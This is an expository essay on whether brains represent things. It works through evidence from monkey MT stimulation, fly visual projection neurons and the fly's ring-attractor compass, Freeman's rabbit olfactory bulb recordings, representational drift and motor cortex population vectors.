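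In the middle temporal area (MT) of a monkey's visual cortex, more than 90% of neurons respond selectively to one direction of motion, and those that share a preferred direction form small columns. In *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception*, Newsome, Britten and colleagues (1990) passed a weak current into such a column while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. A certain percentage of the dots moved together while the rest jumped at random, and the monkeys reported the common direction by looking at one of two lights. The current flowed while the dots were visible on a random half of the trials.

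The current significantly changed the monkeys' choices at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of these it made them choose the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often. The effect was equivalent to moving another 7.7 per cent of the dots in that direction in one experiment, and another 20.1 per cent in a different one. For comparison, in one recording session a monkey needed about 6 per cent of the dots to move together to get 82 per cent of its answers right. Two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart had opposite preferred directions, and stimulating them pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. The positions of the lights varied widely between sessions, so the current probably did not just trigger a particular eye movement.

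The monkeys therefore used this activity as a signal about motion. Recordings could not have established that, because a tuned cell may carry information that later stages ignore. Cicmil and Krug (2015) point out in *Playing the electric light orchestra* that some neurons in visual cortex respond consistently to differences between the two eyes' images that produce no coherent impression of depth.

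The result does not show that MT is the only route to a judgement of motion. When Newsome and colleagues destroyed a few square millimetres of MT, the monkey at first needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge the motion, but it recovered within a week. They had also chosen dots that suit MT neurons and that other mechanisms can make little use of.

Stimulation elsewhere gives less consistent results. Cicmil and Krug report that in one study of face-selective sites in people, stimulating them caused face-related hallucinations or briefly stopped patients from naming familiar faces in two-thirds of cases. In another study, stimulating the fusiform face area had no effect or made patients see a plain spot of light.

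### Making a fly flee from nothing

Lobula columnar (LC) neurons carry signals from the lobula, a late stage of visual processing in a fly's optic lobe, to the central brain. The neurons of each LC type together cover the whole visual field, but their fibres converge on one small region of tissue called an optic glomerulus. In most glomeruli the fibres intermingle, so most information about where something was in the visual field is lost. The anatomy suggests that, as was proposed for the frog's eye, each type of neuron detects one feature, and perhaps each feature drives one behaviour.

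Wu, Nern and colleagues (2016), in *Visual projection neurons in the Drosophila lobula link feature detection*, described 22 of these types. They bred flies in which a single type carried a protein that excites the cell under red light, and filmed the flies in groups in a dish and singly on a tiny platform. For ten of the 22 types, the light made most flies jump, reach, walk backwards, walk forwards or turn. Blind flies with the protein in LC6 or LC16 cells jumped or backed away just as sighted ones did, so they were not reacting to seeing the red light.

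For three types, Wu and colleagues also recorded responses to moving shapes. They activated two types on one side of the brain only.

| Type | What it responded to most | Effect of activating both sides | Effect of activating one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC6 | A dark disc that expands as if approaching | Jumping into flight | Not tested |
| LC16 | A dark disc that expands as if approaching | Walking backwards | Turning away from that side |
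| LC11 | A small moving object | No strong effect | Not tested |
| LC10 | Not recorded in this study | Reaching | Turning towards that side |

The match between tuning and behaviour is closest for LC6. A fly escaping from an approaching disc raises its wings, extends its middle legs and takes off, and it does this faster than a fly that takes off spontaneously. Activating LC6 with no predator in view produced the same sequence, at a speed closer to that of an escape than of a spontaneous takeoff. The frog experiments lacked this kind of evidence.

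The other rows of the table fit the idea of a labelled detector less well. LC6 and LC16 have very similar tuning, yet activating LC6 makes the fly jump and activating LC16 makes it back away. Calling both types "looming detectors" therefore doesn't by itself explain either behaviour. They send their fibres to different glomeruli, so their function depends on their outgoing connections, as it did for the hidden units in Lehky and Sejnowski's network. LC11 has clear tuning, but activating it produced no strong behaviour. Wu and colleagues suggest that if these cells signal a small moving object, activating all of them at once is like showing the fly small objects everywhere, to which there is no sensible response.

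The types also did not match behaviours one to one. Five types made flies jump, and one of these, LPLC2, made them walk backwards about as often. Silencing had weak effects too. Flies with LC16 silenced backed away from an approaching disc as much as before, and silencing LC6 reduced jumping only when the disc approached quickly. Keleş and Frye (2017), in *The eyes have it*, conclude that activity in one type may be enough to start a behaviour that the fly can also produce without it. They add that a natural stimulus activates only a fraction of the cells in one LC type they had studied. Artificial activation shows what a type can make the fly do, which may differ from its role when the fly is looking at something.

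### Knockout training

When several types of neuron contribute to the same behaviour, silencing them one at a time reveals little about how their contributions combine. But even with good genetic tools, experimenters cannot easily silence every combination of two dozen types in living flies. Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, instead built an artificial network in which they could silence any combination. They studied courtship, in which a male fly chases a female and sings by vibrating a wing. Their method, knockout training, has four steps.

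1. In each of 23 groups of males, they blocked the output of a different LC type (two of the groups lost a pair of related types). They then filmed and recorded the males with females. Including 75 control males, this gave 459 pairs.
2. From the flies' positions they reconstructed what each male had seen. The network received the ten most recent frames, about 300 milliseconds of vision, and predicted six things about the male: his forward, sideways and turning speeds, and the probability of each of three kinds of song. All the visual information had to pass through a bottleneck of 23 units.
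3. They assigned each unit in the bottleneck to one LC type, at first arbitrarily. Whenever a training example came from a male with, say, LC6 silenced, they set the LC6 unit to zero before the network made its prediction. For control males, all the units stayed on.
4. A learning algorithm adjusted the connections to reduce the errors, over about 11.6 million examples.

The zeros tie each unit to its type. Suppose only LPLC1 neurons signal the female's size, and the male uses this signal to set his speed. Males without LPLC1 would then ignore her size when setting their speed. If another unit carried information about size, the network would predict these males' speed badly, so training pushes that information into the LPLC1 unit. The method cannot work for a type whose loss doesn't change behaviour, because the behaviour then contains no evidence of what the type does.

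As expected, male flies without LC10a neurons often failed to start a chase, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that flies turn towards the side on which these neurons are activated. Surprisingly, males without LC6 neurons, which trigger jumping, chased more persistently. Losing any one neuron type impaired males' behaviour less than blindness did.

The network reliably predicted what males did in clips held back from training, but an unconstrained network might do that with units that resemble nothing in a fly. To test the units, Cowley and colleagues recorded from five LC types in males that watched a moving spot or a simulated female. The network had never been given any neural data. For the simulated female, each unit's response explained on average about 35 per cent of the variation in the response of its matching LC type, after a correction for noise. Networks of the same design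 did worse if random units, or none, had been set to zero during training. The figure rose to about 65 per cent when the researchers used recordings to fit a weighted mixture of all 23 units to each LC type, so each unit corresponds only roughly to the type it is named after.

### A population instead of a detector

In a population code, many cells together carry each piece of information, and each cell helps to carry several. Almost no unit in the bottleneck followed the female's size, position or orientation alone, though a weighted sum of all the units predicted each of these features well. On average, about a quarter of the variation in a unit's response depended on combinations of these features. For example, the LC10a unit responded to a female in front of the male only when he was close behind her.

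The network's output also depended on many units together. Removing any single unit did little harm to its predictions, so Cowley and colleagues removed units cumulatively, at each step taking out the one whose loss mattered least. When the simulated female changed only in size, they could remove ten units without changing the male's predicted forward speed, but keeping those ten and removing the other thirteen disrupted it badly. In another test, predicting one kind of song required all but two of the units. Most units contributed to several behaviours, including units for neuron types that other researchers had linked to escape.

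These results come from the network, and nobody silenced the same combinations in living males. The last part of the network is fully connected, and training did not favour using few units, so the network could spread a function across many units even if the fly relied on a few. The results also differed in detail between training runs, although many types were necessary in all of them.

FlyWire, a map of the neurons and synapses in a whole female fly brain (a connectome), provides an independent check. If each LC type were a separate channel, its inputs and outputs should be mostly its own. Cowley and colleagues found that 60.2 per cent of the cell types that feed the LC neurons they examined feed at least two LC types, and 45.7 per cent feed at least three. One input type connects to 27 of the 28 LC types in the analysis. Of the cell types that receive LC output, 55.6 per cent receive it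 from two or more LC types. Many LC types also connect directly to one another. Sharing between only two types is a weak test, and a wiring diagram does not show which connections matter during courtship, when the relevant brain is a male's and may be wired differently. Still, this much sharing is hard to reconcile with separate channels.

A single detector may still serve a single behaviour where speed is essential. LPLC2 neurons connect to the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers an escape take-off, and Cowley and colleagues accept that a fast, direct connection may suit escape. During courtship, however, their network uses the LPLC2 unit as part of a signal about the female's size. If that is right, an experimenter cannot tell what LPLC2 activity represents from its tuning alone, because that depends partly on which later circuits are using it at the time. Brette's complaint about fixed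 codes looks justified here, but the silencing experiments show that the male's behaviour depends on these cells.

### A compass on a ring

A circuit near the middle of the fly's brain has a signal that is much easier to read. In 2015 Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman held flies by the head and let them walk on a floating ball, inside a ring of lights that turned as the fly turned the ball. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes their recordings from neurons that divide a doughnut-shaped structure, the ellipsoid body, into 16 wedges. Activity was high in about five or six neighbouring wedges and low elsewhere. This "bump" moved round the ellipsoid body like a compass needle as the fly turned. It stayed put when the fly stood still, and it kept following the fly's turns in darkness.

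A bump that lasts without a visual cue needs something to sustain it. *Coordination through Inhibition* describes the standard answer, in which active cells excite their neighbours while inhibition acts on the whole ring. A toy ring of 16 cells shows why this works. Every active cell gives 2 units of excitation to itself and to each of its two neighbours, and 1 unit of inhibition to every cell on the ring, itself included. At each step, a cell is active if its total input in the step before was above zero. Suppose that three adjacent cells are active:

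| Cell | Excitation | Inhibition | Total | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the bump | 6 | 3 | 3 | Active |
| Either edge of the bump | 4 | 3 | 1 | Active |
| Just outside the bump | 2 | 3 | −1 | Silent |
| Anywhere else | 0 | 3 | −3 | Silent |

The bump sustains itself without spreading. Every cell follows the same rule, so the bump can rest anywhere on the ring. The stable states therefore form a ring, which is why theorists call such a network a *ring attractor*. A second set of cells moves the bump by passing its activity to the next cells in one direction. If these cells add 2 units to the cell one place clockwise of each active cell, the bump gains a cell in front at one step and loses one behind at the next, alternating for as long as the signal lasts.

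The fly has cells for each of these jobs. The model in *A unified mechanism for innate and learned visual landmark guidance* uses three excitatory cell types and one inhibitory type, Delta7. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* shows how one set of cells, which signal how fast the fly is turning, moves the bump round the ring in darkness. Signals about landmarks reach the ring by another pathway and keep the bump aligned with the surroundings when landmarks are visible. In mammals, researchers inferred a similar ring from the activity of head-direction cells, neurons that fire when the head points a certain way, but have not been able to measure the connections between those cells. According to *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, published in 2024, the fly's heading circuit has both the wiring and the dynamics of a ring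 attractor.

### Moving the needle

If the ring is an attractor, it should keep a bump that an experimenter puts there, but it should not keep two bumps at once. In the toy ring, suppose a light adds 4 units of input to three cells far from the existing bump. At the next step both bumps are active, so inhibition doubles from 3 to 6. The old bump's middle cell now gets a total input of 0 and its edge cells get −2, so the old bump disappears. The light keeps the new bump active, and the bump sustains itself after the light goes off.

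Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used a beam of light to create an artificial bump of activity in flies that were fixed by the head but beating their wings. The circuit then maintained this bump. The Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017) reports that the artificial bump suppressed the original, which is how the fly avoids representing two headings at once. The bump's usual width is also evidence that the circuit itself shapes the bump. *A computational model of the integration of landmarks and motion* reports measured widths of about 82° when flies saw a single bar and 85° when they saw a panorama. Such different scenes would be unlikely to produce nearly the same width unless the ring's own connections largely set it.

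None of this establishes that the fly uses the bump to steer. When the same team tried moving the bump in flies flying in the dark, the flies seemed disoriented, but flies may navigate poorly in the dark anyway. Better evidence comes from menotaxis, in which a fly travels in a straight line by keeping a landmark at an arbitrary angle, perhaps 70° to its left. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* reviews earlier findings that short-term menotaxis depends on the compass neurons.

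Giraldo and colleagues (2018), in *Sun Navigation Requires Compass Neurons in Drosophila*, silenced compass neurons in flies that were steering by an artificial sun. The flies then flew straight towards the sun instead of holding arbitrary courses. Green and colleagues (2019), in *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal to guide oriented navigation*, rotated the bump in walking flies that were holding a course. The flies slowed down and turned until the bump was back at its original angle.

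### Both a representation and a dynamical system

A second cartoon, in the style of the fly in its hot chamber, covers the whole loop of ring and body in darkness. Let h be the direction in which the fly is heading, b the angle of the bump round the ring, and g the bump angle at which the fly is content to walk straight on. With k a positive constant,

db/dt = dh/dt,  dh/dt = −k sin(b − g)

The bump turns as the fly turns (left-hand equation), and the fly turns until the bump reaches g (right-hand equation). If an experimenter rotates the bump by 40°, the fly turns 40° the other way and then walks straight on its new heading. If a landmark comes into view, it will restore the bump's original alignment with the surroundings, and the fly will return to its old heading.

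A defender of purely dynamical explanation can correctly say that the equations predict all of this, including the mistaken course, without the word "representation". The toy ring also explains things that the word does not, such as why there is only one bump and why it persists after the light that created it is gone. Saying only that "the bump represents heading" does not explain how a fly keeps track of its heading in the dark.

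But the equations work only because b keeps a fixed relation to h, which the left-hand equation expresses. The experimenters looked for such a relation because they thought the bump was a compass. A ring attractor in a dish, cut off from eyes and legs, would obey the same internal rules but represent nothing. The bump in the fly carries information about heading, its possible positions map onto the possible headings, and the fly steers by it, so it meets the three conditions that Thomson and Piccinini set for a sensory representation. The bump can also misrepresent the heading. In Green and colleagues' experiment, the flies turned as they should have if their heading had really changed. If we include what the bump represents in our explanation, we can account for why those turns were mistakes as well as for the fact that they happened.

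Morgan would object that a thermosensor also tracks something, maps onto it and guides behaviour. But a thermosensor stops indicating the air's temperature once it loses contact with the air, while the ring keeps its reading when the landmark disappears and updates it from the fly's own movements. Without the compass, Giraldo and colleagues' flies could still head for a stimulus, which direct coupling to it allows, but they could not hold a course at an angle to it.

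The fly's own circuits also use the bump without an experimenter to read it, whereas Brette thought codes need one. The angle between the bump and a landmark differs from fly to fly and can change within one fly, so the bump's position on the ring has no fixed meaning by itself. The circuits that turn the fly respond to the difference between the bump's position and the goal. In this respect the ring resembles the groove in Ramsey's toy car.

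Circuits with different wiring can work in the same way. In *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, simulations of the fruit fly's and the locust's heading circuits both worked as ring attractors, but inhibition reached the whole ring in the fly and was more local in the locust. If we described only the connections, we would count two mechanisms. To describe what the circuits share, we have to mention both the ring of stable states and the heading it tracks.

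The bump represents only the fly's present heading, so it is a weaker example of representation than a mouse's imagined routes. The goal angle is a stronger example. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* reports that flies kept to the same goal after twelve hours without a visual cue. They could not have been coupled to the cue while it was absent, so something in the fly must have preserved the goal. The form in which it is stored is unknown, and the researchers could not yet silence the compass neurons during this long-term task to test whether they are involved.

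## The rabbit's olfactory bulb and the case against neural representation

In the fly's compass, a dynamical description and a representational one fit the same circuit. Walter Freeman, a physiologist at Berkeley, came to think that only the dynamical one fits the rabbit's sense of smell. He had spent twelve years looking for the pattern of brain activity that stands for an odour. The patterns he eventually found differed between odours, but they also changed when the rabbit learned something new. He and the philosopher Christine Skarda concluded that the patterns did not represent odours.

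### Sixty-four electrodes on the bulb

The olfactory bulb is the first part of the brain to receive signals from the nose. Each odour excites receptor cells in a different spatial pattern, and their fibres keep roughly the same spatial order when they reach the bulb, so Freeman expected odours to differ in where they made the bulb active. Single neurons did little to distinguish odours, because each responded to several and those further from the nose were no more selective. *Spatial EEG Patterns, Non-linear Dynamics and Perception* (Freeman and Skarda, 1985) describes several attempts to find the expected differences that failed or only partly succeeded. In one, the researchers presented up to 24 odours to each untrained animal and found no consistent difference between recordings with an odour and recordings without. Differences appeared only once an odour predicted something that mattered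 to the animal, such as a shock.

The experiment behind Skarda and Freeman (1987), in *How brains make chaos in order to make sense of the world*, used five thirsty rabbits and two odours at a time. Water followed one odour after two seconds, and the rabbits learned to lick when they smelled it. No water followed the other, and they merely sniffed. Each rabbit had 18 sessions, with ten trials of each odour per session, in three stages:

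| Sessions | Odour followed by water | Odour followed by nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | A | B |
| 7–12 | C | B |
| 13–18 | C | A |

A grid of 64 electrodes, half a millimetre apart, sat permanently on the left bulb and covered about a fifth of its surface. Each electrode recorded the electroencephalogram (EEG), the summed voltage of many cells beneath it. When an alert rabbit inhaled, the EEG usually showed a burst of oscillation at 55 to 75 cycles per second. All 64 electrodes recorded the same waveform almost in step, and only its amplitude varied across the grid. Each burst can therefore be described by 64 amplitudes and drawn as an eight-by-eight greyscale image.

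The researchers then tried to identify the odour from these pictures. They also tested the frequency of the bursts, the small differences in timing between electrodes and the weaker components of the signal, but only the amplitudes of the main oscillation carried information about the odour. Freeman and Skarda report that a statistical classifier sorted an average of 73 per cent of bursts correctly, with a range of 58 to 86 per cent, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

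That average is less impressive than it looks. A chance level of 33 per cent implies three categories, presumably plain air, the rewarded odour and the unrewarded odour. With equal numbers of each, a classifier that recognised plain air perfectly and guessed between the two odours would score 67 per cent.

Comparing only the two odours is more informative. A flexible enough classifier can find spurious differences between any two sets of recordings, so the researchers also applied it to bursts recorded just before each odour arrived, which could not reveal which odour was coming, and counted only the success above that baseline. By this test, the amplitudes could be used to tell the odours apart in the four rabbits that had learned to do so themselves. The fifth rabbit never learned, and its recordings could be used to tell odour from plain air but not one odour from the other. This suggests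 that the patterns are related to the rabbit's ability to discriminate, though only one rabbit failed to learn.

The researchers also left out disorderly bursts, which had lower frequencies and formed no repeatable pattern. These made up about a fifth of the bursts in plain air and nearly half of those during an odour. They chose some filter settings by seeing which ones classified best, which can make a result look better than it is. But the settings agreed with independent estimates from the anatomy of the bulb, and a classifier fitted to one set of bursts worked about as well on others.

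No electrode mattered more than the rest. Accuracy fell gradually as the researchers discarded electrodes at random, and in two rabbits eight were still enough on average. Freeman had spent years looking for spots on the bulb that signalled particular odours, much as Barlow had looked for cells that signal particular things. Freeman now inferred that every neuron in the bulb takes part in every discrimination.

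### What changed when the rabbits were retrained

Within a stage, the patterns for air and the two odours stayed much the same from session to session. Skarda and Freeman wrote that when a new stage began, "the entire set of spatial patterns appeared to change".

This is more surprising given that odour B went unrewarded in both of the first two stages, and the second stage differed only in pairing B with C instead of A. If the entire set of patterns changed, the pattern for B changed too, even though B and its consequences stayed the same. Odour A returned in the third stage, chemically unchanged but no longer rewarded with water. In their reply to commentators, Skarda and Freeman counted nine distinct patterns in each of the four successful rabbits, as expected if air and the two odours each had a new pattern in each of the three stages.

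An earlier experiment with six rabbits had produced a similar result. The researchers paired one odour at a time with a mild shock, moved on to other odours, and then went back to the first. The first odour now produced a new pattern instead of the old one. Without any training, patterns had remained stable for months.

Skarda and Freeman call the change between stages relatively small. It was 7 per cent of the variance that the patterns already showed from session to session within a stage. Each rabbit had a characteristic picture, which the researchers called its signature, and its main outline survived the retraining. "The entire set changed" therefore means that every pattern shifted a little, not that the bulb replaced one set of pictures with an unrelated one.

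A shift of a few per cent could still matter to anything that has to tell odour A from odour B, because the bursts for different odours also differed only by slight variations on the rabbit's signature. The researchers had to subtract that signature before they could classify the bursts well. Whether the shift does matter depends on how the next stage of the brain uses the bulb's output, which the experiment did not examine.

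### Chaos between sniffs

In mathematics, chaos is behaviour that follows exact rules but looks random, because tiny differences in the starting point grow quickly. One example is the rule that replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x). Applying it eight times gives about 0.45 if x starts at 0.300, but about 0.72 if x starts at 0.301.

The bulb's EEG between sniffs looks like noise. Skarda and Freeman estimated how many independent variables a system would need to produce it, and got preliminary values between 4 and 7. Ordinary noise has a great many independent causes, so they took these low values as a sign of chaos.

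In their model, the bulb's resting state is chaotic. When the rabbit inhales, signals from the nose make the bulb's neurons more active and more sensitive to one another. At some threshold, the whole bulb switches abruptly from chaos to a regular oscillation. Such a sudden change in a system's behaviour is called a bifurcation. The oscillation is an attractor, in this case a closed loop in state space (a limit cycle) rather than a single resting point. The model has one such loop for each odour the rabbit has learned to discriminate. All the loops become available at each inhalation and vanish when the rabbit exhales, which leaves the bulb free to respond to the next sniff.

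The odour determines which loop the bulb falls into. When a rewarded odour excites neurons together, the synapses between them grow stronger if the reward has released noradrenaline (a chemical that promotes learning) into the bulb. This links between 1 and 5 per cent of the neurons. On later sniffs the odour excites some of the linked neurons, these excite the rest, and together they drive the whole bulb into the oscillation for that odour. In the researchers' models, strengthening the synapses by only 25 to 40 per cent could make the bulb 40,000 times more sensitive to the odour.

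An unfamiliar odour has no linked group, so the bulb stays in a chaotic state, which would explain the disorderly bursts. Skarda and Freeman describe this state as a way of registering "I don't know". If a reward follows the odour, a new attractor forms. They claim that without chaos the bulb could not learn new odours, because it would always fall into a pattern it had already learned.

The journal printed commentaries with the paper, and several attacked this part. Stephen Grossberg, who built mathematical models of neural networks, pointed to one that he and Gail Carpenter had proved could learn new categories without losing old ones. It contains no chaos, so chaos cannot be necessary for that ability. Michael Corner and André Noest noticed a gap in the paper's own model. Its equations reproduce the waveforms of the EEG well, including those of a seizure, but they treat the bulb as a single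 unit, so they cannot produce the spatial patterns in which information about odours had been found. The simulations therefore did not test the hypothesis, suggested by the recordings, that particular odours have their own attractors.

### The argument against representation

Freeman had once proposed the opposite, that a trained animal keeps a "search image" of the odour it expects, a pattern in the bulb against which it checks what it smells. Freeman and Skarda withdrew this proposal, for several reasons, in a section titled "A retraction on 'representation'".

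The first argument is that saying an attractor in the bulb represents an odour adds no predictions. When we say that the bulb has the attractor, we already predict that, from certain starting conditions, the bulb and the animal will tend to behave in a certain way.

They also thought the notion of representation was inconsistent with the physiology. They took a representation to be a stored pattern that the brain retrieves and compares with the stimulus. The burst cannot be this pattern, because it begins only after the odour arrives. The strengthened synapses cannot be a set of stored templates either, because the brain would have to search them all before it could classify an odour as new, and animals respond to new odours too quickly for that.

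In their third reason, they anticipated Brette's objection that only the experimenter can read a neural code. They wrote that what a representation refers to is "invariably in the brain of the observer".

On the classical view, a representation of odour A is a token that appears whenever A does and means the same thing each time. The retraining results show that the pattern that appears with A depends on whether A now brings water and on which other odours the rabbit has learned since, and that it appears only if the rabbit is motivated. The pattern therefore reflects the rabbit's history and needs as well as the odour, so it is not a token of A in this sense. Skarda and Freeman accordingly described the brain as organising itself in interaction with its surroundings rather than manipulating symbols that stand for them.

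Three years later, Freeman and Skarda (1990) added in *Representations: Who Needs Them?* that biologists had traditionally managed without the word "representation", speaking instead of receptor fields and motor commands, terms that suggest a process rather than a symbol. In *Three Centuries of Category Errors in Studies of the Neural Basis of Consciousness and Intentionality*, Freeman (1997) placed representations in a longer history of borrowed ideas. Physiologists had described the nerves as carrying first animal spirits, then energy, then information, and he thought that each time they had mistaken a metaphor for something they could measure. He criticised Barlow's neuron doctrine, feature detectors and the psychologist J. J. Gibson, although the 1987 paper had cited with approval Gibson's idea that animals perceive opportunities for action.

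### What the patterns could still represent

The retraining results, if reliable, count against any theory in which the bulb produces the same symbol whenever a certain molecule arrives. But the argument doesn't rule out much weaker notions of representation. The 1985 paper's glossary defines representation as a correspondence between a stimulus or response and a brain state, which one might look for by correlating the two. The researchers had found such a correspondence within each stage of training.

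In his commentary, the computer scientist John Barnden asked why, if each learned odour pushes the bulb into its own distinctive state, these states shouldn't be called symbols. They vary a little, but later parts of the brain might extract whatever stays constant or tolerate some variation. Skarda and Freeman replied that one could use the word, but it would no longer have the explanatory role it had in theories of symbol manipulation. Those theories explain thought by logical operations on symbols, and nobody knew how to perform such operations on symbols whose form depends on context.

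This is a fair objection to the view that the brain works like a digital computer, but it does not address the weaker claim that a brain state can stand for something and guide behaviour without taking part in logical inference. The bump in the fly's compass does this, even though no position on the ring has a fixed meaning. Similarly, the pattern for odour A might mean "A" only in relation to the rabbit's other current patterns, and downstream neurons that adjust as those patterns change could still use it.

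The patterns might also represent something other than the odour. Corner and Noest suggested that each one might reflect the response the rabbit was about to make. Within a stage, odour and response nearly always went together, since the rabbit licked to one odour and not to the other. Skarda and Freeman replied that the patterns were as closely related to the response as to the odour. This partly concedes the objection, but the earlier paper contains better evidence against it. Freeman and Skarda report that the classifier could still identify the odour, less accurately but above chance, when they included trials on which the rabbit had responded wrongly or not at all. If the patterns reflected only the coming response, those trials should have led to errors.

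Perhaps the content combines the two, as in "the odour that currently means water". A representation with this content ought to change when the water stops. The result for odour A in the third stage is then what a good representation would show, and it doesn't specifically support the critics of representation. The result for odour B is harder to explain this way, because B meant nothing to the rabbit in either of the first two stages. One could say that B's pattern represents its place among the odours the rabbit is distinguishing, but an account of content that can be so easily adjusted to fit any recordings explains very little. To be useful, it would have to predict something new, such as which pairs of odours a rabbit will confuse after retraining.

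The neuroscientist Donald Perkel asked how the rest of the brain could tell from such a changeable pattern which familiar odour is present. This seems to me the most serious problem for both sides. Skarda and Freeman proposed that the bulb's oscillation drives the olfactory cortex, the next stage, into a new state and so begins the selection of a response. They admitted that they did not know how this happens. But if different patterns in the bulb lead to different states in the cortex, and so to licking or not licking, the brain is using the differences between the patterns, as the stricter definitions of representation require. The rabbits' patterns meet the first of Thomson and Piccinini's three conditions (information) and to some extent the second (a systematic mapping). The only evidence for the third, use in guiding behaviour, is the correlation with the fifth rabbit's failure to learn,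 since nobody imposed the pattern for odour A on the bulb to see whether the rabbit licked.

### Drift without retraining

The patterns in Freeman's rabbits stayed the same until the rabbits were trained on something new. But recordings from single neurons over several weeks have since shown that responses change even when the animal's task and surroundings do not. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

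Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2021), in *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, recorded for weeks from individual neurons in the piriform cortex of mice, which receives the bulb's output. On any one day, the neurons' activity was enough to tell the odours apart, but their responses to the same odours kept changing. A linear classifier, which bases its decision on a weighted sum of the neurons' activity, did well on the day it was trained but performed close to chance 32 days later. Pairing an odour with a shock did not stabilise the responses to it. Daily exposure to an odour slowed the drift, which sped up again when the exposure stopped.

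This looks like stronger evidence against fixed tokens than Freeman had, since the change was large and required no new learning. It also counts against the part of his account that tied new patterns to reward and learning, because these responses drifted without either, and giving an odour new importance did not stop the drift.

The bulb may be steadier than the piriform cortex. In *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb*, Shani-Narkiss, Beniaguev and colleagues (2023) imaged the bulb's output neurons in mice. The responses to odours differed greatly between waking and anaesthesia, but changed comparatively little over months within either state. This agrees with the stability of the EEG in Freeman's untrained rabbits, though an EEG averages over many cells and could stay constant while individual cells changed. If the mouse result holds generally,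 the piriform cortex drifts even though its input is fairly stable.

One explanation is that the changes leave intact whatever later stages read. Imagine two cortical neurons and a later cell that adds up their spikes:

| | Odour A | Odour B |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| A month later | 2 + 4 = 6 | 0 + 2 = 2 |

Both neurons' responses have changed, but the later cell still receives the same totals and needs no adjustment. A classifier trained on the first day might have relied on the first neuron alone and classified anything above three spikes as odour A. A month later it would classify both odours as B. The failure of Schoonover and colleagues' classifier therefore does not rule out a stable readout, because a classifier fitted to one day's data need not identify the combination that will last. If such a combination exists, it is the representation, and it was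 a mistake to look for the representation in single neurons.

Evidence from another brain area suggests that this is only part of the answer. In *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from the parietal cortex of mice that ran a virtual maze over many days. The drift interfered with a fixed readout less than random changes would have, but some of it still steadily reduced the accuracy of any fixed readout.

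Later stages may therefore have to keep relearning. Rule and colleagues calculated how much the connections to a later cell would have to change to keep up with the drift, and found the amount physiologically achievable. On this explanation, a pattern stands for odour A because the circuits that currently receive it respond to it as A, and next month another pattern will stand for A. This resembles Freeman's view, but it keeps the notion of representation that he wanted to drop, since the relearning is needed only because the cortex has to continue to signal to later circuits which odour is present.

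Relearning is difficult to explain in the piriform cortex because the most obvious way to relearn an odour is to encounter it again, yet the responses drifted fastest when the mice did not smell the odour daily. If a mouse recognises an odour at the first sniff after a month without it, practice with that odour cannot have updated the readout. Either some stable combination of responses survives, or the brain updates its connections using activity it generates itself, or recognition depends on other areas that also receive input from the bulb.

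The remaining explanation is that some drift is an artefact. An electrode can shift and pick up a different neuron, and an animal may gradually change how it sniffs, moves or pays attention. Jensen, Kadmon Harpaz and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term stability of single neuron activity in the motor system*, recorded from rats for weeks while the animals repeated stereotyped movements. The activity of individual neurons in the motor cortex and striatum was highly stable, and small changes in the rats' behaviour accounted for what little drift occurred. If all drift were of this kind, it would not count against fixed representations.

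But not all drift seems to come from changes in an animal's surroundings or behaviour. In *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments*, Climer, Davoudi and colleagues (2025) used virtual reality to control what mice saw and smelled far more tightly than an ordinary maze allows. Differences in the mice's surroundings and behaviour did not detectably alter how fast their place cells drifted. The best predictor of a cell's stability was its excitability, and more excitable cells drifted less. This suggests a cause inside the hippocampus, but it doesn't show whether the drift is useful to the animal, perhaps by marking when something happened, or is merely something that later circuits have to compensate for.

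## Movement codes or population dynamics in monkey motor cortex

Freeman offered a dynamical model of the rabbit's olfactory bulb in place of representations, but the model could not produce the spatial patterns at issue. The motor cortex, which sends signals to the muscles through the spinal cord, has provided a better test. Researchers have fitted both kinds of explanation to the same motor cortex recordings and simulated each to see whether it reproduces their findings. On the representational view, each neuron's firing reflects some property of the movement, such as its direction. On the dynamical view, the neural population's present state largely determines its next one, and this sequence of states produces the movement.

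### Directional tuning and the population vector

In 1982 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues recorded from the motor cortex of monkeys that moved a handle from a central point in various directions. Many neurons had a preferred direction, for which they fired most, and fired less the further the movement was from it. Wang, Chen and Cui (2022), in *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, give the standard equation:

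D = b + a cos(θ − PD)

Here D is the neuron's firing rate, θ the direction of the movement, PD the preferred direction, b the baseline rate and a the strength of the tuning. A single neuron cannot specify a direction, because directions equally far to either side of the preferred one produce the same rate. Georgopoulos therefore combined many neurons into a *population vector*. Each neuron contributes an arrow along its preferred direction, whose length is its firing rate minus its baseline. If the rate is below baseline, the arrow points the opposite way. The sum of the arrows points approximately in the direction of the hand's movement.

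Suppose four neurons have b = 20 and a = 10, and the monkey reaches at 30°, where 0° is to the right and 90° is straight ahead:

| Preferred direction | Firing rate | Rate minus baseline | Contribution to the right | Contribution ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (right) | 28.66 | 8.66 | 8.66 | 0 |
| 90° (ahead) | 25 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 180° (left) | 11.34 | −8.66 | 8.66 | 0 |
| 270° (back) | 15 | −5 | 0 | 5 |

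The total is 17.32 to the right and 10 ahead, which gives an arrow at exactly 30°. Without the fourth neuron it would point at about 16°, so the method depends on preferred directions being spread evenly around the circle. This matters less with a large population. The population vector came to be used to control prostheses from brain activity.

Moran and Schwartz (1999), in *Motor cortical representation of speed and direction during reaching*, found that activity followed the changing speed of the hand as well as its direction, and they related firing rate to both in one equation. Other researchers found tuning to force, posture or the path of the hand. These properties tend to vary together during a natural reach, so it is hard to tell which of them a neuron is tuned to.

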